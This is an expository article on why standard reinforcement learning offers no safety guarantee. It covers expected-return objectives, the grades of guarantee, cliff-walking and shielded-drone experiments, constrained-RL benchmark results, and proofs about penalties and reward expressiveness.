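# Why standard reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee in risk-critical settings

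## What reinforcement learning optimises and what a safety guarantee would promise

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward for what it does, without being shown the correct action, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, healthcare and the fine-tuning of language models among its uses. In several of these, a mistake can injure someone, break a machine or lose a lot of money, so researchers ask what safety guarantees the method provides.

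### The agent and its objective

The learning program is the *agent*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At each time step the agent observes its current situation, or *state*, chooses an *action*, receives a *reward* and moves to a new state. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. The usual mathematical model is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

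*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer et al., Communications of the ACM, 2025) uses a delivery drone as its example. The states are cells of a grid laid over a few buildings, and the actions are north, east, south and west. If the drone flies north from one particular cell, it reaches the next cell with probability p, and with probability 1 − p a south-westerly wind pushes it diagonally into a building. The agent normally starts without knowing p.

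What the agent tries to maximise is the expected discounted return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

π is the policy, J(π) is its score, and rₜ is the reward at step t. The *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The sum inside the brackets is the *return* of a single run, and E is the expectation, the average over all the runs the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. Standard reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for the policy with the highest J(π). This formula accounts for safety only if a designer includes it in the rewards.

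Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks without an end and favours getting things done sooner. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting can also be read as assuming that each step has a probability of 1 − γ of being the last. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the agent in effect plans about two seconds ahead, and a crash ten seconds away carries about 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one.

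Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return that should follow each action in each state. After each step, they move the estimate a little towards the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Others, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard choice in robotics, adjust the policy directly to raise the average return of the runs they have sampled. With either approach, the agent learns about danger only through rewards in runs that took place.

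### Exploration, neural networks and simulators

An agent that always took the action it currently rates highest could settle early on something mediocre and never find anything better. So it has to *explore*, which means trying actions with uncertain effects to learn about them. The simplest way is the *epsilon-greedy* rule, under which the agent takes its top-rated action with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with a small fixed probability ε. Murphy tabulates the result for two actions and ε = 0.1. The agent picks the lower-rated action 5% of the time whether the ratings are 5.1 and 4.9 or 9 and 1, so it picks an apparently disastrous action as often as a slightly inferior one. Cliff walking, a textbook exercise, illustrates this effect. If the lower-rated action at a certain spot would wreck the drone, a 5% chance of taking it on each pass adds up to a 64% chance of a wreck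 over twenty passes. Designers can shrink ε as learning proceeds, or use rules that avoid low-rated actions, but the agent still has no experience on which to base its rating of an action it has never tried.

On a small grid, the agent can store its estimates in a table with one entry per state and action. Camera images or the joint angles of a walking robot have far too many possible states for a table, so *deep* reinforcement learning uses a neural network that generalises from states the agent has visited to new ones. This makes hard tasks learnable, but it also makes the policy's behaviour in new states hard to predict. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that such networks can act unsafely under rare conditions. Even checking whether the network ever picks a forbidden action within a given range of inputs is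 NP-hard, and in the worst case the computing time of exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. A policy that passes this check at every step can still cause an accident as small errors build up over a long run.

Learning also takes a great many attempts, which are slow to run on a real machine, so robotics researchers do most of the training in simulators. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained policies for a humanoid robot in simulated ten-second episodes, randomly varying the friction, the pushes on the body and the sensor errors, and then ran them on the real robot without further training. Exploration is much less dangerous in simulation because a fall does no damage, but safety on the real robot then depends on how well the simulation covers real conditions.

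### Three grades of guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proof that, under stated assumptions about the environment, the agent will meet a stated requirement. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, point out that a guarantee can only come from the assumptions and structure written into the problem. If the model leaves out gusts of wind, a proof that the agent will avoid collisions holds only when there are no gusts.

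Call any event that the requirement forbids a *violation*. Guarantees then come in three grades:

- An **absolute** guarantee: no violation ever happens, whatever the environment does within the model. Shields, which block unsafe actions, originally aimed at this.
- A **probabilistic** guarantee: P(at least one violation within T steps) ≤ δ, where T is a stated time and δ a stated limit.
- A guarantee **in expectation**: E[total cost of violations in a run] ≤ d. Here d is a limit on the average, and single runs may exceed it. Constrained MDPs, which add a cost to the usual model, normally use this form.

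Absolute guarantees are often impossible. Könighofer and colleagues give the case of a drone that shares the air with other aircraft, which might behave so erratically that no policy could rule out a collision. The fallback is a probabilistic guarantee, whose strength depends on the period it covers. A violation risk of 0.1% per step adds up to about 63% over 1,000 independent steps, and approaches certainty with no time limit. Papers differ in the period they use. Brunke and colleagues define their probabilistic level separately for each time step, whereas the "joint chance constraint" in the survey by Wachi and colleagues covers the whole run. Proving that a system stays within the stated limit is also difficult, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard probabilistic shields do not guarantee it.

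The guarantee in expectation is the easiest of the three to misread, because it limits only the average. Suppose a rule allows a delivery drone to spend an average of at most one second per flight above a school playground. A drone that stays away on 99 flights out of 100 and hovers there for 100 seconds on the other meets this guarantee, since its average is one second. It fails an absolute guarantee, and it also fails a probabilistic one that caps the chance of entering the zone at 0.1% per flight. A second drone that flies over a corner of the playground for one second on every flight has the same average, so it also meets the guarantee in expectation despite committing a violation each time.

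The same thing happens when an algorithm does the optimising. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) has a toy problem in which going left earns one point and causes one unit of damage, and going right ends the run. If damage must never exceed five units, the best policy goes left exactly five times. If the limit applies only to average damage, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn five points on average, but with the second, about a third of runs exceed five units of damage and roughly one in forty reaches twenty.

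The two weaker grades are linked by an inequality that Wachi and colleagues set out. The chance of any violation can never be larger than the expected number of violations, because each run with a violation adds at least one to the count. If the expected number is at most 0.01, the chance is at most 1%, but a limit of one or more gives no useful bound. The reverse does not hold, since a policy with rare but long violations can satisfy the probabilistic limit and fail the expected one. Mestres and colleagues make the same point for robots, where a suitably strict limit on expected cost implies a limit on collision probability but is not equivalent to it.

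Any of these grades can apply during training, during use of the finished policy, or both. Brunke and colleagues want both for robots, since a fall during training can break hardware. A policy trained entirely in a simulator needs little protection while it learns, but an agent that learns on patients or on a planetary rover needs it from the first action. Proof of safety in one period does not carry over to the other. A finished policy may be provably safe even after many crashes in training, and safe training does not guarantee safe use if conditions change afterwards.

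### The central claim

Könighofer and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "does not provide safety guarantees during learning or deployment". During learning, an agent that does not yet know the consequences of its actions may pick a harmful one. During deployment, even an agent that always acts on its best current knowledge may choose an unsafe action. Mestres and colleagues say much the same of standard algorithms. Both papers assume the claim rather than prove it, and then propose a remedy, so the claim needs support from elsewhere.

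Standard reinforcement learning gives no safety guarantee for three reasons. Its objective is an average, so frequent small gains can outweigh a rare catastrophe. An agent without prior knowledge has to make mistakes to learn, because it finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. Finally, a finite amount of experience cannot rule out rare events, and the agent learns nothing about a danger that never comes up in training.

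An agent trained without a safety guarantee may still fail rarely. The method comes with no proof of safety, but how often its agents fail has to be measured. In one simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone whose only safety mechanism was a penalty for violations eventually learned to avoid collisions. It crashed while learning, and nothing ruled out another crash later. On a simulated squatting task, Mestres and colleagues found that ordinary PPO with a well-chosen penalty was about as safe as their own method. However, the right size of penalty varied a lot between tasks, and they knew of no clear way to choose it in advance.

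A system can also have a safety guarantee and still fail often. A drone with a proven 5% limit on collisions may crash on one flight in twenty without violating its guarantee. A guarantee also may not apply if the method is used in conditions that don't meet the assumptions of its proofs. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of these assumptions, and that the robots were safer in practice than the proven bounds would suggest. Their humanoid's good behaviour is evidence that the method works, but it does not show that the guarantee held.

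Much of the dispute over safe reinforcement learning comes from people answering one of these questions with evidence about the other. Proofs are the right way to settle the question of guarantees. A single environment in which the best-scoring policy causes a violation is enough to prove that maximising return does not secure safety in general. Such a proof does not show how common such environments are, or whether a given warehouse is one.

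Simulations can measure how often failures occur under conditions the experimenter controls and can repeat, but they measure rare failures poorly. A thousand independent simulated flights without a crash are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true crash rate of about 0.3%, or about thirty crashes a day for a fleet that makes 10,000 flights daily. Marzari and colleagues therefore hold that testing alone cannot rule out such failures. A simulator also omits any conditions its builders did not think of.

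Reports from real systems can reveal those omissions. But they seldom state how many hours the system ran without incident, which is needed to work out a failure rate, and they often leave it unclear whether the learned policy, a sensor or an operator was at fault. Rules and business practice instead show how much assurance regulators, insurers and customers demand before they accept a system, and who pays when it fails. We can learn little about how often agents fail from a regulator's insistence on proof, but that insistence determines whether a good record without a guarantee is enough for an agent to be deployed.

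## Simulated experiments: the cliff, the drone and the safety benchmarks

In a simulator, an experimenter can let an agent crash thousands of times, change one thing, retrain it and see what difference the change makes. Researchers have studied unsafe behaviour this way in settings ranging from a 48-square grid to humanoid robots with neural-network policies.

### Cliff walking

The smallest of these settings is cliff walking, Example 6.6 in *Temporal-Difference Learning*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid (S) and has to reach the bottom right corner (G). The ten squares between them are the cliff (C).

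```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .     17 steps by this row
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .     15 steps by this row
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .     13 steps by this row
S  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  C  G
```

In O'Reilly's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, the agent can move north, south, east or west, and each step gives a reward of −1. A step onto the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Rewards are not discounted, so the return is their sum. The agent explores with the epsilon-greedy rule. Weatherwax's (2007) program for the exercise, *learn_cw*, sets ε to 0.1, so one action in ten is random.

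The exercise compares two learning rules, Q-learning and SARSA. Both keep a table with an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows action a in state s, and after each step they move it by a fraction α of the gap between the old value and a new target:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor, which equals 1 in this exercise. The rules differ in a single term. Q-learning uses the highest estimate in the next state, whatever the agent goes on to do there. SARSA uses the estimate for a′, the action that the agent really takes next, even if it is a random one. (The name spells out the five quantities in the update: s, a, r, s′, a′.)

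This term determines which route the agent learns. Suppose the agent is walking along the edge and a random step south takes it over the cliff. Both rules lower the estimate for "south" on that square. But Q-learning updates the estimates for earlier squares using only the best action on this one, which is still "east", so the fall doesn't lower them. The agent will still rate the edge as the best route, however often it falls.

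With SARSA, the effect spreads to earlier moves. Once the agent has fallen from a square, every later random step south from it also lowers the estimate for the move that brought the agent there. Each square along the edge ends up looking about 2.5 points worse than it otherwise would, since the agent has a 2.5% chance of losing 100 points on it. That adds up to roughly 25 points over ten squares, whereas a detour through a higher row loses only two or four. In IntroRL's *Chapter 6 TD Learning*, which reruns the textbook's examples in code, the Q-learning agent walks along the edge and the SARSA agent takes the safer route along the top of the grid.

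The edge route is dangerous for as long as the agent explores. On each of the ten squares above the cliff, the agent picks a random action with probability 0.1, and a quarter of those actions are steps south, so it has a 2.5% chance of falling. It gets past all ten squares with probability 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78, which leaves about a 22% chance of a fall on each crossing. Because it has to start again after a fall, it averages about 0.29 falls for every time it reaches the goal, which lowers its return by about 29 points. From the next row up, the agent falls only if it takes two random steps south in a row, which happens on about 0.6% of crossings. The start square adds another 2.5% on any route, because the cliff begins immediately to its east. During training, the agent that has found the shortest path therefore collects a lower return than the one that takes a detour.

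The order reverses if the designer switches exploration off after training. Nothing else in this grid is random, so the Q-learning agent now reaches the goal in 13 steps every time and never falls, while the SARSA agent takes up to four more steps than it needs to. If the designer instead lowers ε gradually to zero while SARSA is still learning, its agent should also end up walking along the edge.

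Stone's lecture slides, *CS394R Reinforcement Learning*, give the conditions under which SARSA and Q-learning converge. SARSA requires a policy that gradually stops exploring, while Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. In this grid, those actions include stepping off the cliff from each of the ten squares along the edge, so the proof that Q-learning finds the best path assumes an unlimited number of falls.

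The exercise isolates exploration as a cause of violations, because nothing else in the environment is random. If wind pushed the agent south on 2.5% of its steps, switching exploration off would not remove the danger. But Q-learning would then learn to keep away from the edge too, because the falls would result from the step east itself and lower that step's estimated value.

### The drone experiments

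*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two experiments with a delivery drone on a grid, one of which includes wind. In both, the agent receives a reward for reaching the target, a penalty for a violation and a small penalty for every step. Könighofer and colleagues trained it using PPO with default settings, both with and without a shield, which here removes unsafe actions from the agent's options.

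In the first experiment, a second drone shares the airspace. Könighofer and colleagues computed the shield assuming that this drone actively tries to cause a collision, so the guarantee holds however the drone behaves. Results were averaged over five runs. The shielded agent had no collisions, while the unshielded agent had so many that the plot of its running total over 120,000 time steps needed a scale up to 1,500. The unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward as the shielded one, but took several times as long to do so. Most of the difficulty in this task lies in avoiding the second drone, which the shield handled from the start.

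The shield contains a correct model of how both drones can move, while the unshielded agent had to learn this by colliding. The experiment therefore shows how much this prior knowledge reduces collisions, but not how many collisions are unavoidable without it. Another algorithm, or PPO with better settings, might have needed far fewer.

In the second experiment, the drone was alone among buildings, but the wind in each cell had a 5% chance of displacing it. The researchers compared no shield with three shields, whose risk thresholds were 0%, 3% and 5%. Each shield blocked an action if the risk of a crash within 20 steps would exceed its threshold even with the safest flying afterwards. Training lasted 400,000 steps. The lower the threshold, the fewer violations occurred.

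The four agents also learned different routes. The agent without a shield took the shortest and narrowest path, where it ran a relatively high risk of hitting a building. The agents with the 3% and 5% shields still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls. The agent with the 0% shield flew all the way around the buildings, which took longer and earned less reward.

The agents with the 3% and 5% shields learned faster than the unshielded agent and earned more reward. Judging by the reward collected in training, the unshielded agent failed to find a route that was safer and also earned more reward. The result is therefore better evidence of a failure to learn than of an objective that favours risk, even though a few steps saved on every flight can outweigh an occasional crash in the total reward. Showing that a reward function favours the riskier route requires calculating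 the best policy, because a training run may not find it.

### Safety Gym

Grid experiments are easy to understand, but real drones don't move from cell to cell. In November 2019, OpenAI introduced *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for studying the problem in robots that move continuously. The long-term aim was an agent that is safe even while it learns, such as a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without first having any.

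Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a main suite of 18 environments. Each one places a simulated robot in a space with hazards, and the layout changes at random for every episode so that the agent cannot succeed by memorising a path. At each step the environment returns a reward for progress on the task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour. The researchers recommend judging an algorithm on three measures: the final policy's return, whether the final policy keeps within the cost limit, and the average cost over all of training. The third measure is needed because the first two do not count unsafe behaviour during training.

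Their comparison included ordinary PPO and its forerunner TRPO, both of which ignore safety costs. This was to check that the tasks were not "trivially" safe, meaning that an agent could not become safe just by doing the task well. If ordinary PPO had avoided the hazards, the environments would have been useless for comparing safety methods. Its unsafe behaviour was therefore a design requirement, so it does not show how often PPO is unsafe in general. The same caution applies to the results of every later benchmark built on this plan.

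The constrained algorithms in the comparison were of two kinds. The *Lagrangian* versions of PPO and TRPO subtract a penalty from the reward and adjust its size as they go:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average cost − limit))

Here λ is the penalty per unit of cost and η sets the speed of adjustment. The penalty grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. The other algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), recalculates the penalty from scratch at every update. CPO has stronger theory behind it, but the researchers were surprised to find that it performed poorly compared with the Lagrangian methods. Its guarantees hold under idealised assumptions that leave out the approximations involved in training a neural network.

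### Standard and constrained algorithms in 2026

Safety Gym's successor, Safety-Gymnasium (2023), is now the usual benchmark. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes, the agent incurs a cost for touching a hazard, knocking one out of place, leaving the safe region or exceeding a speed limit. In *CRAX* (2026), Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues present a faster benchmark of the same type that runs entirely on a graphics processor. Their experiments took two weeks in total, and they estimate that the same experiments would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

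CRAX has eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In one, a simple robot drives to a series of goals past hazards. In others, a humanoid has to run without exceeding a speed limit or move forward under a low ceiling, and a robot arm has to reach a target without crossing forbidden areas. Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms for 500 million steps per run, repeating each run with ten different random seeds. They counted a final policy as safe if its cost averaged less than 25 per episode over 128 test episodes. In tasks that add one unit of cost for each step in violation, a safe policy could still average nearly 25 such steps per episode.

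The table gives the number of tasks on which each algorithm stayed within the limit, calculated from the percentages Tomilin and colleagues report. The last column counts the tasks on which each algorithm had the highest reward among those that stayed within the limit.

| Algorithm | How it treats cost | Level 1 (of 8) | Level 2 (of 8) | Level 3 (of 8) | Total (of 24) | Best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
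| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 7 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty up and down | 7 | 8 | 8 | 23 | 2 |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the penalty more responsively | 8 | 4 | 7 | 19 | 1 |
| PPOSauté | Adds the remaining cost budget to the state | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| P3O | Raises the penalty after violations | 5 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | Restricts each update of the policy | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 | 6 |
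| CRPO | Alternates between raising reward and cutting cost | 6 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 3 |

Ordinary PPO exceeded the limit on 21 of the 24 tasks. In a recorded episode of the goal task, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO steered around most of them and still reached 31. In another recorded episode, on a task that rewards circling around a point, PPO spent the entire time outside the permitted area. The PPO agents never received the cost signal, so training gave them no information that their behavior was unsafe.

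PPOCost is a fairer test of standard reinforcement learning because its reward includes a simple penalty for unsafe behaviour. It kept within the limit on seven of the eight easiest tasks, but on only two of the hardest.

The seven algorithms that take cost into account exceeded the cost limit in 57 of 168 cases, about a third. Much of this reflects a trade-off between earning reward and staying within the limit, and no algorithm was best at both. PPOLag almost always stayed within the limit, but it acted cautiously and seldom earned much reward. P3O had the best safe reward on eight tasks but exceeded the limit on seven others.

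Small choices can change these rankings. By lowering one general PPO setting, which limits how far the policy can move in an update, Tomilin and colleagues raised the rewards of three algorithms on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, the previous leader. The number of runs also matters. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean in either direction with two seeds and 22% with five, and further seeds narrowed it only slightly. A comparison therefore needs at least about five runs, the number used in the first drone experiment.

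In the results above, the agents received positions, joint states and distance readings as numbers. When the researchers gave four of the algorithms camera images instead, none learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained algorithms earned less reward than before and still did not reliably stay within the limit. These results are probably more relevant to robots that depend on cameras.

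The gap between standard and constrained algorithms also appears when the standard algorithm is MPO instead of PPO. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MPO as its unconstrained reference on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Its two constrained methods had substantially fewer violations than MPO and kept a competitive reward.

### Why constrained algorithms exceed their limits

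In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) looked more closely at how violations arise and how long they last. They compared their constrained algorithm, CSPO, with eleven others on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, again with a cost limit of 25. They used five seeds, and each run lasted ten million steps.

On PointGoal, where a simple robot drives to goals past hazards, the returns and average costs at the end of training included these:

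| Algorithm | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| CSPO | 23.8 | 23.7 |
| IPO | 23.4 | 27.5 |
| PPO-Lag | 21.8 | 22.0 |
| EPO | 20.2 | 24.6 |
| FOCOPS | 15.6 | 30.8 |
| CPPO-PID | 6.4 | 25.1 |

CSPO stayed under the limit of 25 on all nine tasks. PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian method that did so well in CRAX, exceeded it on four, and IPO exceeded it on eight. Most of these excesses were small. PPO-Lag, for example, averaged 25.5 on the humanoid task. The worst came in a task where a simulated car has to press buttons, with at least four of the algorithms averaging between 32 and 35.

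Those figures describe the last 100 of 500 training epochs, each of 20,000 steps. Even the best algorithms often exceeded the limit earlier in training. On PointGoal, CSPO was over the limit in an average of 66 epochs, PPO-Lag in 112 and FOCOPS in 215. On the car and button task, PPO-Lag was over in 214. These counts probably exclude the first 150 epochs, as the paper's definition of violation frequency does. If so, PPO-Lag was over the limit in about 60% of the remaining 350 epochs on the car and button task.

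Belouadah and colleagues trace much of this to a delay in the Lagrangian method. The penalty λ starts to grow only after the cost exceeds the limit, and it takes several rounds to become large enough to have an effect. By then it may be too large, which makes the agent overcautious. The cost then falls well below the limit, the penalty shrinks and the cycle repeats. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that most of the algorithms it compared had trouble settling on a consistently safe policy because they kept oscillating near the limit.

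CSPO adds a correction that takes effect as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. To avoid overshooting, the correction is smaller where the cost is more sensitive to changes in the policy. The agent got back under the limit in between two and eight epochs on average, depending on the task, while PPO-Lag needed between five and 26. Even so, an agent that takes five epochs to recover has run for 100,000 steps with its average cost over the limit.

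CSPO also did not always have the fewest violations or the highest return. On a button-pressing task with the simpler robot, it exceeded the limit in 104 epochs, compared with 83 for PPO-Lag, though it recovered more quickly each time. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running task, FOCOPS achieved a return of about 2,870 within the limit, and CSPO achieved about 2,010.

Even with faster correction, we should still expect violations near the limit, because taking more risk on these tasks generally brings more reward, so maximising reward favours using the whole cost budget. On five of the nine tasks, CSPO's average cost was between 23.4 and 24.5. Unless the episodes are almost identical, an average so close to the limit of 25 means that many of them exceed it. The benchmark allows this because it limits only the average cost.

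Some safety requirements must hold at every step, so a low average cost is not enough. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can damage the hardware beyond repair. A policy with an average cost of 24 passes the benchmark but would be useless for protecting the joints. Researchers who aim at stricter requirements have to adapt the benchmark. *Stochastic Decision Horizons*, for instance, converts the budget d into a threshold of d(1 − γ) for each step, which is 0.25 for a budget of 25 and a discount factor of 0.99.

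*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) comes closer to eliminating violations on the same benchmark by adding a filter that intervenes before the agent can carry out an unsafe action. Even approximate filters greatly reduced violations during training, in some cases to zero, and the agents did at least as well as those trained with constrained algorithms. As with the drone's shield, the improvement depends on knowledge about danger that the agent did not have to gain through its own mistakes.

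### Causes and failure rates

Simulation is most useful when the experimenter changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. The two cliff walkers differ by one term in an update rule, so we can be confident that this term explains why one of them walks along the edge. Most of the algorithms in CRAX are variants of PPO trained on the same tasks, so the large difference between PPO and PPOLag must come mainly from how they treat cost. Investigators can rarely draw such a clear conclusion from an accident with a real robot, because they cannot repeat the same events with a different algorithm.

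The failure rates depend largely on the experimenter's choices. If we lower ε from 0.1 to 0.01, the chance of a fall per crossing drops from 22% to about 2.5%. In CRAX, the share of tasks on which ordinary PPO exceeded the limit rose from 75% at the first level to 100% at the third, because the researchers had made the tasks harder. They also chose the limit of 25, and a looser limit would have produced fewer failures with the same driving. Many of the violations were also mild, such as a few steps above a speed limit or a foot on the wrong part of the floor.

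We therefore can't conclude from CRAX that 88% of robots trained with PPO are unsafe, or from the results for PPOLag that a Lagrangian penalty makes 96% of them safe. To estimate the rate for a particular warehouse, we would need data from that warehouse on how often its robots come close to people or shelves, how much time they save by cutting corners there, and how well the simulator reproduces their sensors and brakes.

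## Proofs about the objective: what expected reward and penalties can secure

To see whether the objective itself favours unsafe behaviour, we can leave learning out and calculate which policy has the highest expected return.

### An optimal policy that falls off the cliff

In another version of the cliff-walking grid, exploration is switched off, and the rewards are still −1 for a step and −100 for a fall, which sends the agent back to the start. On each of the ten squares above the cliff, the agent has a 0.1% chance of slipping over the edge, whichever way it tries to move. It can't slip on any other square.

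The edge path takes 13 steps. The agent gets past all ten squares with probability 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.99, so it falls about once in a hundred trips. When it falls, it loses 100 points and wastes the six or seven steps it has already taken. This lowers the expected return by about 1.07 points, from −13 to −14.07. The next row up is safe but takes 15 steps, for a return of −15. Any detour around the slippery squares takes at least two extra steps, so the optimal policy is to walk along the edge. Even a perfect learning algorithm would settle on this policy, and the agent would keep falling about once in a hundred trips.

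If the designer raises the penalty tenfold, to 1,000, the expected return of the edge path drops to −23.1 while the safe row stays at −15. The optimal policy now never falls. It switches from the edge path to the safe row at a penalty of about 192.

The penalty sets how many steps avoiding a fall is worth. At a penalty of 100, the agent takes the edge path because it saves about 200 steps for every fall. To choose a penalty that rules out the edge, the designer has to know roughly how slippery it is. If the chance of slipping is 0.01% per square instead of 0.1%, the edge path saves about 2,000 steps per fall, and an agent with a penalty of 1,000 goes back to the edge. With a penalty of P, the agent accepts the edge whenever it falls on fewer than about 2/P of its trips. Raising P lowers the risk of falling that the agent will accept to save two steps, but no value of P rules out the edge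 for every possible degree of slipperiness.

### Requirements that a single reward cannot express

In the slippery grid, changing one number is enough to make the optimal policy safe. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked which requirements have a suitable reward at all. They consider the kind of reward that standard reinforcement learning uses, which is *scalar* (a single number per step) and *Markovian* (dependent only on the current state and action). In their main results, a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the task does.

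They start with tasks that involve several quantities, such as speed and falls. A single reward can express such a task only if the task amounts to a weighted sum of those quantities with fixed weights. A threshold constraint, such as "be as fast as possible, but keep average falls below a limit", does not. Suppose the limit is one fall per 1,000 trips and there are three policies:

| Policy | Steps per trip | Falls per 1,000 trips | Rank under the constraint |
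|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 0.9 | 1 |
| C | 13 | 1.1 | 3 |

B is the fastest policy within the limit, so it should come first. For B to score higher than A, the penalty per fall must be below 1,111, because B saves one step but adds 0.0009 falls. For B to score higher than C, the penalty must be above 5,000, so no single penalty ranks B first. A weighted sum subtracts the same amount for every fall, whereas the constraint ignores falls below the limit and rules out any policy that exceeds it. In the exceptions that Skalse and Abate list, the constraint makes no difference because every policy meets the limit, no policy does better than the limit, or the two quantities rank all policies identically.

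Risk aversion is similarly hard to express through a reward. Most people would take a certain $900,000 over a 50% chance of $2,000,000, although the gamble is worth more on average. Economists model this with a concave utility function, in which each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new reward can have a return that is such a function of the old return. If two rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions in the same order, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, and this change does not affect the agent's attitude to risk. The limit arises because whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how much the agent has earned so far, and a Markovian reward does not depend on the past.

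The condition on the discount factor matters little, since designers usually set it to 0.9 or more. A more important limitation is that the proof covers all sequences, including ones that cannot occur in a given environment. If each state can be reached by only one path, as in a branching tree, the state shows which path led to it, and a designer who knows the whole tree can write a risk-averse reward for it. That reward would not work in a different environment.

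The third kind of task concerns what the agent *could* do. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the agent to avoid states from which it cannot return, even if it never does return. In any single known environment, an ordinary reward can rank policies the same way as the task does. But to write that reward, the designer must list every state from which the agent cannot reach the start, and these states are often not known in advance. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward works across all environments, except for tasks that only appear to depend on what is possible.

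### Ranking all policies or only picking the best

These results depend on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate justify this requirement by noting that training hardly ever finds the optimal policy in complex problems such as robotics. The reward must therefore also correctly rank the imperfect policies that training may produce.

With a penalty of 1,000, the optimal policy in the slippery grid never falls. But the edge walker, which can fall, scores −23.1, higher than the −30 of a clumsy agent that wanders safely for 30 steps. If training stops before it finds the safe 15-step path, it may well produce the edge walker.

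Most of the difficulty disappears if the reward only has to single out the best policy. For any policy that chooses one definite action in each state, a reward of 0 for that action and −1 for every other action makes that policy the only optimal one. This would work for policy B in the table, but the designer would have to know policy B already, which would make learning unnecessary.

Even under the weaker demand, no Markovian reward makes a randomising policy, such as playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the *only* optimal one. But limits on average violations often call for randomisation, as in the first section's policy of going left with probability 5/6.

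### A finite penalty that rules out failure

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for one important class of problems, a large enough penalty makes every optimal policy safe.

Their theorem concerns systems with a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Some other states are doomed, meaning that failure follows whatever the agent does. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the example of a car that has not yet hit a pedestrian but is too close and too fast to stop. All remaining states are viable, meaning that some policy avoids failure from there forever.

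Massiani and colleagues make these main assumptions:

- The system is deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result.
- Rewards are bounded, and the agent starts in a viable state.
- There is a time T within which every doomed state leads to failure.

Under these assumptions, there is a finite penalty p\* above which all optimal policies avoid failure from every viable state. These policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an agent that never fails never incurs it.

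Thomas and colleagues derive a simple formula for a sufficient penalty in a closely related setting, where the agent pays C at every step after a failure. An unsafe action can earn at most the maximum reward r_max for H steps, where H is the longest possible time to failure, and then −C forever. A safe action leads to at least the minimum reward r_min forever. The safe action is therefore better whenever

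C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Discounting multiplies a penalty H steps away by γᴴ, so the designer has to enlarge C by a factor of 1/γᴴ to compensate. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 and γ is 0.99, C must exceed about 1.1 when failure follows within 10 steps, 2.7 within 100 steps and 23,000 within 1,000 steps.

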